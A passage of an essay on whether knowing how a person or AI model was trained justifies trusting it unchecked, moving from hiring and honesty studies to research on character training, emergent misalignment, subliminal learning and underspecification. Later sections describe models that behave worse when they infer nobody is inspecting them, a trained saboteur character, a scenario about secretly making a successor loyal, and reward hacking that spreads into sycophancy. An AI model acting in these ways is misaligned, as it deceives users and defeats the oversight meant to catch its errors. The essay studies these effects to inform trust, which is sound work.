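| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Biographical data, scored from past results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 62% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Biographical data, scored by judgement | – | 0.22 | 0.14 | 57% |
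| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

Much of the drop since 1998 comes from how psychologists correct the raw correlations. Two supervisors rating the same worker agree only moderately, with a correlation of around 0.6, which makes any measure look less predictive than it is. Psychologists therefore divide the raw correlation by the square root of 0.6, which raises 0.31, for instance, to 0.40. Sackett and colleagues accept this correction but object to the size of a second one, made because employers see how people perform only if they hire them. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the scores of those hired vary much less than those of all applicants, and the correlation shrinks. But in about 80 per cent of the studies, psychologists had tested people already in the job, whom employers had mostly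 chosen by other means. The proper correction for those studies is usually under 10 per cent, whereas earlier summaries had often added about 40 per cent.

Years of experience is the simplest measure of a person's formation in the table, and it barely predicts job performance. The 1998 figure came mainly from workers already in a job and related their performance to their time in that job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, the longer technical paper behind the revision, uses a newer analysis of relevant experience before hiring. Someone who has worked in a pharmacy for ten years may have kept learning or may have stopped after the first year, and the number of years doesn't distinguish the two. The psychologists had too little information to recheck the older figures for educational level and for ratings of applicants' training, so there is no comparable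 revised estimate for the measures closest to Ruth's diploma.

Biographical data come from questionnaires about an applicant's past. Experts can decide which answers ought to indicate a good worker, or the employer can give points for the answers that went with good performance among earlier employees. In 18 studies that scored the same questions both ways, the second method did clearly better. So an employer who knows that farm children have made good kennel staff has a better basis for hiring Owen than one who reasons that farms teach responsibility. Some of the questions ask what applicants did, not how they grew up, so the 0.38 partly reflects past conduct rather than upbringing.

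Work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, are purely evidence of conduct, and they predict no better than biographical data. Two careful reviews of integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and attitudes to rules, estimated their validity at 0.44 and 0.18. Nobody has explained the disagreement, partly because many of the underlying studies are unpublished, so the average of 0.31 combines two figures that can't both be right. Both reviews measured validity against overall job performance, and supervisors who rate employees may never learn who was stealing.

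Employers normally combine several measures. The average revised validity across all combinations of five common measures is 0.47, so of two applicants, the one with the higher total score is the better worker about two times in three.

### Honesty in different situations

Job ratings are weak evidence of what people do when nobody is looking. In the 1920s, the American psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied this by giving thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought they were unobserved. For example, they let children mark their own test papers after secretly recording the original answers. In *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928–1930), they reported that a child who cheated in one kind of situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The typical correlation between two tests was around 0.2. They concluded that honesty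 was mostly a set of specific habits rather than a general trait.

Later psychologists thought they had gone too far. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest. The correlation of 0.2 also understates how consistent children are, because a single act is a poor measure of a person and an average over many acts is much steadier. If any two tests correlate at 0.2, a child's average over nine tests will correlate with the average over nine others at (9 × 0.2) / (1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 0.69. Owen's mother, who has seen him in hundreds of situations, may therefore be right about how honest he is in general.

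That average is less useful to the widow, who needs to know what he will do in her house with her dog. If the tests have only a general tendency in common, even someone who knew a child's general honesty perfectly could predict a single test with a correlation of only about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. If upbringing worked entirely by making children more honest in general, even complete knowledge of what had happened on the farm couldn't help the widow predict one act better than that.

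Conduct in one particular kind of situation can be much steadier. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (2020) concerns New York taxi drivers who take needlessly long routes, which visitors to the city are unlikely to notice. Drivers who made detours almost always made them, and drivers who didn't almost never did. Those who took longer detours also took them more often. This steadiness alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since a driver who doesn't know the streets would also take long routes every day. The drivers all worked in the same city, so their setting can hardly explain all of the difference between them. The economist who did the study thinks cultural attitudes plausibly explain part of it. That would be an effect of formation, but the claim is modest, and a passenger who knew about a driver's last fifty trips wouldn't need to know where he grew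 up to predict whether he would make a detour.

Setting doesn't explain all good conduct either. *Honesty in the city* (Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) tested taxi drivers in Mexico City who couldn't expect to meet the passenger again or gain a reputation. The drivers were remarkably trustworthy, even after haggling over the price, though the researchers had predicted that haggling would make them less so. Hardin's account would have trouble explaining their conduct, because they had no continuing relationship to protect.

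### The home that siblings share

To learn whether upbringing affects adult conduct, researchers often compare twins. Identical twins have essentially the same genes, and fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. Suppose that on some measure of antisocial conduct, such as fighting or theft, identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3. The standard calculation doubles the difference between these correlations and attributes the result, 40% of the variation, to genes. Subtracting 0.4 from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0.1, so the shared home accounts for 10%. The other 50% is attributed to measurement error and to influences the twins didn't share, such as different friends.

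Twin and adoption studies of antisocial conduct in adults have mostly found that the shared home accounts for less of the difference between people than genes do. The home's influence tends to be greater in childhood. Growing up together therefore does less to make brothers behave alike as men than most parents would expect.

The neighbour's report about Owen can still help the widow. Kind and careful parents also pass on their genes, and if those genes partly explain why their children turn out kind and careful, knowing what his parents are like would help her predict what Owen will do. This would be the family version of selection. The neighbour would be wrong only in crediting the farm for how Owen turned out.

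The calculation also leaves out some of what people mean by upbringing. It assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect their conduct, which critics have long doubted. Parents may raise two children quite differently, and the method counts those differences as unshared. More importantly, it measures only what makes people differ. If every home in a country taught children equally well not to steal, the lesson would account for none of the variation in theft, even if nobody would be honest without it. Few children in such studies are likely to have grown up like Baier's war orphans, so having no home could have terrible effects even if the studies attribute only a small share of the variation to the home.

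### Signs that are hard to fake

Asch's team could look up where each obstetrician had trained. A patient or an employer usually knows only what the doctor tells them, and Baier thought even framed certificates were easy to fake. An impostor can buy a forged diploma or show a genuine one that belongs to somebody else.

Taxi drivers face a more dangerous version of this problem. In Belfast during the Troubles, gunmen sometimes posed as passengers, and in New York at least 250 livery cab drivers were murdered between 1990 and May 2002. A driver has a few seconds to decide whether the person at the kerb is a passenger or a robber. A smile shouldn't reassure him, because a robber can easily smile too. A familiar face is much better evidence because it is hard to fake.

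In signalling theory, a branch of game theory, a sign is completely reliable if it costs honest people less than they gain from being believed and costs impostors more than they would gain. A certificate fails this test if an impostor can forge it for £100 to get a pharmacy job worth £20,000 to them. If the employer telephones the college, the impostor also needs an accomplice in the registrar's office, who may demand more than the job is worth, while the call costs an honest applicant nothing.

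Signs that impostors can fake can still be useful where impostors are rare. Suppose every trained applicant for a job has a certificate and half of the untrained applicants forge one. If one applicant in twenty is untrained, fewer than 3 per cent of the certificates are false. If half of the applicants are untrained, a third of the certificates are false, even though they look the same. Employers therefore need more reliable signs in trades that attract more impostors.

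Drivers can also go wrong by looking for a quality that has nothing to do with danger, or by misreading a sign. Some people in Northern Ireland believe that Catholics have eyes set closer together, which is false, so a driver who judges by it will learn nothing about his passenger. The widow could make similar mistakes about Owen. Farm children may be no gentler with animals than other children, and she may take his muddy boots as a sign of farm work when he has only been playing football.

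The best signs of training are often things that only a trained person can do. Fricker's hearer uses one when he listens for whether Owen can say where the needle goes. A structured interview works similarly when it asks every applicant how they handled a specific problem, which may be one reason it does well in the table. There is no equally good test for honesty. Ruth can show in an hour that she knows the maximum dose of a drug, but a thief could say anything she might say to show that she won't steal it. Long training helps a little, because people looking for quick money rarely complete four years of lectures. But this effect comes from selection rather than from what the training teaches, and it disappears if the drugs are valuable enough.

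### The weak question and the strong one

These studies support the weak claim that knowing how people were formed gives some reason to trust them. How much depends on what one knows. An obstetrician's residency is informative because the researchers checked what its earlier graduates had done, whereas years in the trade predict little better than chance.

On the strong question, whether such knowledge can replace checking, the small size of the links is only one difficulty. An employer who chose staff with measures as good as the best in the table would still pick the worse of two applicants about a third of the time. Better data might improve the predictions. Another difficulty is that the obstetricians all worked in hospitals, with nurses beside them and the possibility of a lawsuit if things went wrong. The 10.3 per cent is therefore the complication rate of well-trained doctors whom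 other people could watch and correct. A hospital that stopped reviewing their work because they had trained at good programmes would be changing one of the conditions under which the researchers measured that rate.

The New York drivers came closer to working unchecked, at least when the passenger didn't know the city. Their conduct was about as predictable as human conduct gets, but the predictor was how they had driven before.

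## Whether a model can be trusted or only relied on

A man whose mother has moved into a nursing home lets a language model handle her post. The model reads scans of her letters, answers the pharmacy and the pension office, and pays bills from an account with a few hundred pounds in it. He doesn't check what it does, because he has no time to read the letters himself. If he had hired a bookkeeper instead, people would say that he trusted the bookkeeper. Several philosophers deny that he can trust the model, however well it does the job and however much he knows about its training.

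### The missing goodwill

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) applies the distinction between trust and reliance to medicine. A man in pain can trust the GP who has treated him for 15 years, which on Baier's view means counting on her goodwill. Hatherley concludes that patients can only rely on a medical AI system, because it has no motives, including goodwill towards them.

Hatherley's second argument is about blame. A patient who trusts a doctor puts her under an obligation, and he can blame her for neglecting it. If an AI system gets a diagnosis wrong and the patient dies, people look for someone else to blame, such as the designers or the hospital. Hatherley thinks that trusting such a system makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise in the east. He also thinks doctors ought to defer to a system once it diagnoses better than they do, and he worries that patients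 will then depend on something they can't trust for decisions they used to leave to a doctor they could trust.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, draws the same conclusion about AI in general. People can have confidence in a system, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes, but in his view it can't betray them or act out of goodwill or commitment. He objects to calling AI "trustworthy", as the European Commission's expert group did, partly because the word helps companies avoid responsibility, for example by letting a carmaker blame a crash on the car's own decisions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense, according to Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*.

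Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and regarded anything more general as speculative. The model that handles the mother's post isn't narrow in this sense, since it could also write a complaint to the gas company or explain her prescription. That doesn't refute him, because his main premise is that nothing matters to a system that can't feel anything, and a wider range of skills isn't evidence that a system can feel.

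It is less clear that something must have feelings to be trusted. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Karen Jones says that one can trust only things that have wills, but she counts firms and government bodies among them. If customers can trust a bank, which has no feelings, then feelings can't be necessary, unless those of the staff somehow count as the bank's. Jones added that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which would allow trust in a machine that is enough of an agent.

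### Definitions that let machines in

Other writers drop the requirement of goodwill. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) say that a person trusts an AI model if she believes it will keep to some contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The contract is the behaviour she expects, and they insist that it be stated. A loan officer might trust a credit-scoring model to predict who will repay without trusting it to treat applicants of different races equally.

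On this account, a user's trust is warranted if it comes from the model's real ability to keep the contract. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of its interface is right only by luck, since she would trust it just as much if a fault ruined its accuracy.

Trust that rests only on knowledge of training has a similar weakness. If something corrupted the model's parameters after training, the loan officer would know just as much about its training and would go on trusting it. Training is still better evidence than the interface because it helps cause the model's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues mention a doctor whom people trust because she graduated from a prestigious school, but the reason to trust the school's graduates is that it examines them rigorously. The exams are evidence of conduct, and they could have caught a student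 whom the teaching had failed.

Kearns (2022), in the undergraduate thesis *Contextual Trust*, argues that people trust someone to do something in a particular context. Kearns's English friend earned an American driving licence in a quiet suburb, and Kearns lent him the car until he drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. The friend may still drive alone in the suburb, but in the city Kearns goes along. Kearns thinks that people can trust AI systems in the same conditional way. His example also shows that an agent's formation can justify trust in some contexts but not others. Learning to drive in the suburb was good grounds for trusting the friend there, and a model's training may likewise cover pharmacies well and solicitors badly.

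Kearns adapts the rest of the definition from C. Thi Nguyen, who thinks people can trust even a rope. In Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, a novice climber keeps testing the rope and telling herself it will hold, while an experienced one gives it no thought and so can concentrate on the climb. To trust something, in this sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning whether it will do its job. Nguyen doesn't claim that a rope can deserve moral criticism, and he accepts that trust in people's goodwill is another form of trust. But he points out that earthquake survivors speak of the ground betraying them. They still rely on the ground as much as before, so they must have lost something more than reliance.

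The son who has stopped reading his mother's letters has this unquestioning attitude to the model. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher, Esi, who studies how reliable human memory is, her own included, but turns up for the doctor's appointment she remembers making. She questions memory in general but trusts each particular memory. On this account, the son could study the model's training closely and still trust the model, as long as he didn't go on to question each payment.

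The attitude may be foolish. In *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, Tallant agrees that people do trust objects, but his title says they shouldn't. Nguyen distinguishes what trust is from the grounds for it, and he uses the example of an old rope to show which grounds he thinks matter. A climber deciding whether to use the rope wants to know what has happened to it since it was made, not whether the manufacturer meant well. A model's parameters don't wear out, but the developer may replace the version the son read about with a newer one, and he may not notice.

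*Beyond the algorithm* sets out Simion and Kelp's account, which gives a machine's origins a larger role. On this account, an agent is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and goodwill makes it more trustworthy but isn't necessary. An AI system's obligations come from what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. This explains why the son can say that the model *ought* to pay the right bills. But the designers' intentions only help determine what the model ought to do, and knowing them doesn't tell him whether the model does it.

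Philosophers haven't settled on any of these definitions. According to *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), Durán and Pozzi argued in 2025 that trust requires something beyond reliability, such as goodwill, moral commitment or responsibility. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* draws on African traditions that base ethics on relationships, and it asks for moral responsiveness and accountability from AI in healthcare. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) defends the view that people can appropriately trust AI that nobody can explain, given a sound inductive basis, presumably a record of past success. Neither side says much about training. A training record seems unable to show the moral qualities that Durán and Pozzi and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* require, and Robertson's argument apparently doesn't need one.

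### Performance, process and purpose

Psychologists who study automation have mostly asked the more practical question of how people decide how much to trust a machine. Lee and See gave one of the most influential answers in 2004. Baltes and colleagues explain that this model is largely about whether a person's trust matches what the system can do, since too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse.

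Lee and See give three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. They match these bases with three qualities people look for in one another: ability, integrity and benevolence.

Performance is evidence of how a machine behaves. Process and purpose are closer to knowledge of how it was formed, because a person can learn about both before the machine has done anything. A simple ship's autopilot, for example, turns the rudder in proportion to how far the ship is off course. A captain who has read this rule knows the process, and if she also knows that the designers meant it for the open sea, she won't use it in a harbour. Lee and See say that people can estimate performance from the process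 and infer the process from the designers' intent. The hospital manager reasoned similarly from Ruth's college to her prescriptions.

Knowing how the designers made the autopilot is almost the same as knowing how it works, because the engineer who wrote the rule can read it. But a language model's developer may know every step of its training and still be unable to say how it decides that a bill is genuine. So knowing how a model was trained is less than knowing its process in Lee and See's sense.

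Purpose is easier to learn, because some developers publish the character they are aiming for, but training may not have achieved it. Lee and See were also describing what makes people trust machines, and a well-written statement of purpose can win people's trust even if the training failed.

### Whether a trained disposition could do the work of goodwill

Suppose a firm writes to the mother offering to clear her gutters for £400, payable in advance, and the son's instructions don't mention gutters. A bookkeeper who cared about his mother would telephone him before paying. A model trained to protect the interests of the people it works for might also withhold payment and message him, though neither he nor the developer had foreseen the letter. If it did, its disposition would have protected the £400 as well as goodwill would have.

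It is also more than a habit, which Baier thought insufficient for trust, because it protects the mother in new situations. Baier ruled out fear too, because fear can hide ill will, but ill will that never showed in anything the model did would not harm the mother.

In a passage Hatherley quotes, Russell Hardin says he wouldn't trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover and try to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. For Hardin, the trusted party must take his interests into account because they are his, while the model would look after anyone's post. But a good nurse looks after any patient she is given, and her patients don't trust her less because of that.

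If Ryan is right that AI systems don't feel, goodwill offers something that the disposition can't. The bookkeeper might lie awake worrying about a missed payment, and the mother might be glad that somebody cared. Such concern hardly matters for paying bills, but it could matter a great deal to someone who talks to a model because she is lonely.

In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a model has learned to act in people's interests or to do what people approve of, because with most letters both lead to the same reply. The replies differ when the son would be pleased with a result that was bad for his mother.

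### Dispositions that somebody else installed

Ryan retells a story by Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot driver. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's code meant it could not freely have done anything else. If that is right, a model's trained concern for users may not count as its own goodwill either, because the developer put it there. Perhaps it is only the developer's concern, passed on through the model.

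An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele makes this objection harder to dismiss. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, until her dean hires brainwashers who replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. Yet Ann's devotion seems to be her own in a way that Beth's isn't. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control what she valued.

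One reply is that parents install dispositions too. Nobody asked the father's daughter, at three, whether she wanted to be honest. If a disposition had to originate with the agent to be her own, nobody would have dispositions of their own. Mele's explanation avoids this result because a small child has little capacity to control her mental life, so her parents have little to bypass, and an older child can argue with them and drop some of what they taught her.

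By the same standard, a model's first training seems to bypass nothing, since there was no earlier agent whose values it could override. In this respect a new model is more like a child than like Beth. A developer who later retrains the model to replace one set of dispositions with another is closer to the dean. The comparison with children is also limited, because the daughter can look back on her upbringing at thirty and reject part of it, while any lasting revision of a model has to come from the developer.

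Someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do can mostly ignore whether its values are its own, because Beth will be at her desk tomorrow as surely as Ann. Ownership matters more for how long the prediction holds, since another dean could have Beth's values removed again. It also matters why the values were installed. Baier described wives whose parents raised them to serve an arrangement that exploited them. A company that trains a model to look after its customers also wants them to keep paying, and the son might reasonably ask what the model would say if the bill his mother didn't need were the subscription to the model.

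### When the model knows why people rely on it

Baier's moral test is whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A model may not know things the way people do, but it can have the information. The text it learned from may describe how developers train models, and the son can tell it that he won't check the payments because he has read about the training.

If the training gave the model a stable tendency to protect the mother's money, the son's message changes nothing, and his reliance passes the test, as the manager's trust in the shopkeepers' daughter did. But if the training rewarded payments that looked right to an inspector, and the model learned to tell when someone was inspecting, the message removes what kept the payments honest, much as a wife's fear fades once she finds out that her husband is counting on it. A published account of the training might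 read the same in both cases.

The test is mostly a thought experiment for a husband and wife, but a developer can run something like it. It could give the model 1,000 invented letters, tell it in half of the conversations that the son reads everything and in the other half that he reads nothing, and compare the number of mistakes. If the model made 10 mistakes in the first half and 30 in the second, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Equal numbers would be reassuring only if the model hadn't recognized that the letters were invented.

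Passing the test means less for a model than for a person, because the test works only on someone with enough pride to resent being exploited. Parents rarely manage to train all the pride out of a child, but a developer might quite easily produce a model that responds cheerfully to any account of why people rely on it.

### If only reliance is possible

If Hatherley and Ryan are right and the son merely relies on the model, he still has to decide whether to read the letters. The hospital manager's calculation about Ruth used only error rates, so it would give the same result for a machine. The strong question, whether knowing how an agent was formed is enough to stop checking it, therefore remains almost unchanged. The problem of discretion also remains, because the son can't list in advance every letter that his mother might get.

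Too much checking can offend a builder or a friend because it shows a lack of trust. That reason not to check doesn't apply to a model that can only be relied on, so the main reason left is the time checking takes. Baltes and colleagues report an argument by Ferrario and Loi that explanations of an AI system's output can't directly contribute to trust, because reading them is a form of monitoring. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to rely on the system.

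Questions about betrayal apply instead to the people behind the model. If the model pays out the whole account to a swindler, the son may have a grievance against the company, and Ryan allows that people can trust the organizations that develop AI. The son can use the training record to learn how the model was formed, which helps him predict what it will do, but the record is also evidence of the company's conduct. It could show that the developers were careful and honest, and that they meant well by people like his mother. The son would then have good reason to trust them, but not yet to leave the letters unread, since careful people can also train a model badly.

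## How far training fixes a model's dispositions

The company behind the son's model can describe its training truthfully and still be wrong about what the training produced. Experiments can show how easily that happens. Researchers can train two copies of a model, change one thing in the training, and compare what the copies do, which is not possible with a person like Ruth, who can't go through pharmacy college again with a different lecturer.

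### What the developer intends

According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic has trained every Claude model on a constitution, but the text has changed a great deal. A 2022 version had fewer than 350 words. A more substantial one followed about half a year later and guided the first Claude Anthropic released. The current text dates from 2026. Someone who knows only that Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution therefore doesn't know which version shaped the model she is using.

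Users can learn from a model's constitution what would count as a failure. It is harder to show that training on the constitution caused any good conduct, because the model may have behaved that way already. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) addresses this problem with constitutions of five rules each. Three rules require the model to be honest, to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation, all of which it partly did before training. The other two require it to be pro-America and to prefer six cheeses that are more common in America to six European ones. If the model starts to recommend those cheeses, the constitution is almost certainly the reason. The researchers then reward the model for breaking the rules, to find out what this does to its trained character.

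### Training a character on purpose

Companies don't publish their full methods for training a character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a version that anyone can copy. They started with three small models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They chose eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur, and wrote each a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

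Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, then answered a set of prompts as the character, and the small model answered the same prompts in its ordinary manner. The researchers trained the small model to make the in-character answers more probable and its ordinary answers less probable. They then had it write 10,000 texts about its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself, and trained it on those too.

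To see what training had changed, the researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. GLM 4.5 Air then judged from the answer which trait the model had picked. They used 25,000 answers to rank the traits by how strongly a model favoured them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The constitutions listed only desired traits, but the models also became less likely to choose the opposite ones.

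The characters were fairly hard to dislodge. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual bland way, and the trained model then had to continue after the prompt "Tell me more". A classifier trained to recognize the eleven characters scored 0.95 out of 1 on the continuations from Llama and Gemma and 0.86 on those from Qwen. For models trained without the self-written texts, it scored between 0.66 and 0.84.

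These results support the view that training gives a model roughly the character its developer describes. Three models with different pretraining ended up with similar preferences after training with the same short document and procedure. But the tests mostly measure style. When someone asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic Llama makes a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but both decline to help. A trait that shows in every sentence is much easier to verify than honesty about money. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the answers that the models learned to imitate and judged the results, and the researchers acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity.

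The method also trained in the saboteur character, whose constitution describes giving advice that sounds helpful but misleads. The Llama version's score on a set of science questions fell from 59.2 to 41.9 per cent, perhaps because it was giving wrong answers as instructed. So a company's use of character training is no reason to trust its model unless one knows which character the company aimed for.

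### What a model reads about AI

Pretraining comes before any of this, and developers often treat it as neutral preparation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the discussion of AI in a model's pretraining data affects its behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion word fragments each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

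The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Researchers call that choice misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers and users want. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

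| What the model read | Scenarios that the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped on scenarios they had never described, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. The bad documents had no effect there.

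All four models then went through the same post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained with the good documents. Post-training therefore didn't remove the effect of the earlier training. Adding the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of the training before post-training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

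After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model that had read ordinary text. Someone who knew only what each model had read would have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily target bad behaviour that a model picks up early, but this is a guess. The model that had read documents about good AI became slightly worse during post-training.

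The researchers trained each model only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Choosing the decent option on a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would act decently, and Hartshorne and May found a similar gap between moral knowledge and conduct in schoolchildren.

### Insecure code, bird names and cats

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In the examples, the model wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), this can make a model misaligned on prompts unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In another experiment by Betley's group, fine-tuning on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

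A likely explanation is that the examples fit more than one disposition. A model that leaves security holes only in code would produce them, and so would a model that is generally willing to harm its users. Either disposition lowers the training penalty, so the outcome depends on which change is easier for a model that has already read much of the web. Similarly, old bird names suit both a Victorian and a bird-watcher with an old book. This explanation is only a sketch. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list several competing theories and say that testing them takes more examples than researchers had.

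Training examples alone don't determine a model's dispositions either. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B on insecure code and another on secure code. The original model gave unsafe answers to 40.75 per cent of a set of hostile prompts. The figure rose to 45.4 per cent after the insecure code and to 47.85 per cent after the secure code, so the security holes don't seem to have caused the increase in this model. Perhaps almost any narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's habit of refusing.

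Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varies a good deal from question to question. From the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning, they could predict fairly fine differences in how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The effect therefore depends on the original model as well as the fine-tuning. In one case, they also varied the pace of training, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. So the misbehaviour was apparently not just a chance result of a single run.

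Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data about business skills and was surprised to find later that this data had made the model more dishonest, even though it had chosen the data and could read all of it. It left that training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the new model was quite a bit more honest but did somewhat worse with people trying to trick it, probably because the dropped training had also covered that.

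Anyone who reads the insecure code can see that it is flawed, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can also pass through data that looks innocuous. They told one model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers like 845, 778, 982. Then they trained a second model on the lists alone. The second model sometimes took on the trait, and might name cats when asked for its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

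Maiya and colleagues note that both models in this work came from the same pretrained model. That suggests how the trait might pass from one to the other. The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the first model picks, and the easiest way for a second model with the same starting parameters to copy those choices may be to shift towards cats as well.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a common fine-tuning shortcut in which developers train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. If subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, it is a less alarming fact about language models. But it would still be a problem for anyone who reasons from a description of the training, because whether the same lists of numbers passed on the preference for cats would depend on a technical choice that most descriptions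 would leave out.

### Many models fit the same data

Machine learning researchers call training underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind that the developers set aside for testing. For example, suppose training shows a model only that two numbers add up to 10. The pairs 5 and 5 and 9 and 1 both fit, and no further test of the sum can distinguish them. But if the model is later used to find the difference, the first pair gives 0 and the second gives 8.

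*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that, even before chatbots, the same training often produced models that behaved differently. The researchers trained an image-recognition model 50 times, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. On ordinary held-out photographs, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

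They found the same in medicine. Ten models that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning. Two of them were almost equally good at judging how likely disease was on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly differed on a fifth type. A hospital with that fifth type could have read a complete account of the training and still not known how well the model it bought would judge the likelihood of disease.

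The researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch 5 times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with scores between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured how closely the models' associations between jobs and gender followed the actual share of women in those jobs. The correlation was 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. The researchers had not set out to teach the models this association, and their scores on the ordinary test did not reveal it.

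*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring this problem by counting how many different models one can train under the same constraints. The more there are, the less the training determines which one results. The paper suggests using this number to help decide how far to trust a model.

It is less clear whether today's language models vary as much from run to run. Tice and colleagues cite work that found language model training surprisingly stable across random starts. Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved run and didn't find one, which also suggests stability. But when Ye and colleagues repeated some fine-tuning on the same data, the side effect from the first run didn't always recur.

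### Reward for looking good

Post-training can also push a model towards the wrong disposition, because it rewards whatever scores well. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers are right about 98 questions in 100. On those 98, a model disposed to tell the truth and a model disposed to say what the raters believe will give the same answers and get the same ratings. On the other 2, the second model will be rated higher. Over a million questions, training would reward agreeing with the raters instead of telling the truth 20,000 times, and would never reward telling the truth when the raters are wrong.

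Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method. For example, a model that should write a working program may instead write one that only passes the tests. The behavior spreads beyond coding. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, though nobody had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar results from other groups and suggests that the model learns to aim for a high score, whatever the task.

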